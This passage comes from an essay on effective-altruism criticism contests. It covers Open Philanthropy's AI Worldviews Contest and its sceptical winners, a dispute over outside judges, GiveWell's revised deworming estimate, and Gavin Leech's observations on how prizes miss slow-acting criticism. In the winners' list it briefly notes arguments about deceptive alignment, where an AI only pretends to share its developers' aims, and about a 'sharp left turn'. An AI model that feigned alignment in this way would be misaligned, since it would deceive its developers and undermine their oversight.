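The philosopher David Thorstad, who had won $1,000 in the earlier contest, asked Open Philanthropy to add outside judges. He argued that its staff had strong and unusual views about AI and that like-minded groups are prone to groupthink. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, shared the concern about groupthink but replied that outsiders would find it harder to judge what would change Open Philanthropy's thinking. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are compelling. He had a point about finding the truth, but outside judges might have chosen essays that Open Philanthropy, which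 had the money, would then have ignored.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. The winners were mostly sceptical of AI risk or of short timelines (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize of $50,000 for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for rejecting evolution as evidence for a "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly outrun its alignment. David Wheaton put the chance that deceptive alignment would arise by default, with a system only pretending to share its developers' aims, at under 1%. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential threat. The remaining prizes went to Zach Freitas-Groff and to Bates, who won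 $25,000 in both contests.

None of these essays assessed a research agenda directly, but several attacked assumptions that agendas depend on. If Wheaton is right, for example, work meant mainly to catch deceptive AI systems is much less valuable than its supporters think.

The list of winners counts against the suspicion that insiders only reward criticism they already agree with. But the judges didn't have to believe an essay to give it a prize, and Schukraft wrote that they sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. In the comments, he said the winning entries should not be read as "collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest aimed to find the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views.

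Readers asked which essays had changed which judges' minds, and how. One was upset because the list of winners made it look as if Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. Another, apparently Mowshowitz, feared the effort would be wasted because nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found useful. No answer appears in the discussion. Open Philanthropy also doesn't seem to have linked any later grant to a winning essay. Its spending on AI safety has grown considerably since then, so the sceptics didn't persuade it to withdraw.

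Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The institute had not entered the contest, and Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's other research.

### What changed afterwards

The entry with the clearest effect on funding won one of the $1,000 prizes in the Red Teaming Contest and was unrelated to AI. In it, Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had overestimated the lasting benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell agreed that its model should allow more for benefits that fade over time. It said that correcting this earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants.

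This criticism had advantages that criticism of an alignment agenda rarely has. GiveWell had a public, quantitative model, so the critics could show what was wrong with it and GiveWell could work out how much the error mattered. There is no comparable model of how much interpretability research reduces the risk from AI, so a critic of interpretability can be right and still be unable to identify a specific estimate that should change.

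Gavin Leech, a judge who read 170 entries, offered another reason why prizes may miss important criticism. In *What I learned from the criticism contest* (Leech, 2022), he wrote that a fundamental challenge persuades readers slowly. They pay slightly more attention the next time the problem comes up, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten the essay. If so, judges who have a month to decide what has changed their minds will tend to choose smaller points they can accept at once.

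Leech also found that most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. He suggested that effective altruists might be ignoring their critics, that the critics might not be reading earlier work, or that there might just be a limited number of obvious objections. He and others planned a public "bug tracker" to keep valid criticisms in view. This would have addressed a weakness of the contest, whose organisers had no general procedure for checking whether anyone acted on the winning entries. They did ask Sempere, who wrote the private winning post, to report within a year on how its target had responded, or to publish the post if its main claims were still unaddressed.

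Belfield's entry was one of Leech's favourites, partly because an "apparent information cascade in AI risk circles" had been bothering Leech. An information cascade is a form of herd behaviour in which each person who adopts a view makes it look better supported to the next. An essay prize could help by supplying a new argument, but neither contest included a survey of how many people had doubts.

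No one appears to have run a contest for criticism of alignment agendas in 2025 or 2026. In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, an EA Forum user asked whether such prizes would return now that FTX was gone, and said they had been an effective way to get useful criticism. Another essay contest on the forum invited criticism of a series of philosophical posts. The organiser put the posts' author on the panel with a collaborator and one outside philosopher. When a reader questioned this, the organiser agreed it wasn't ideal, but said that other experts with the right knowledge had not been willing to put in the time.
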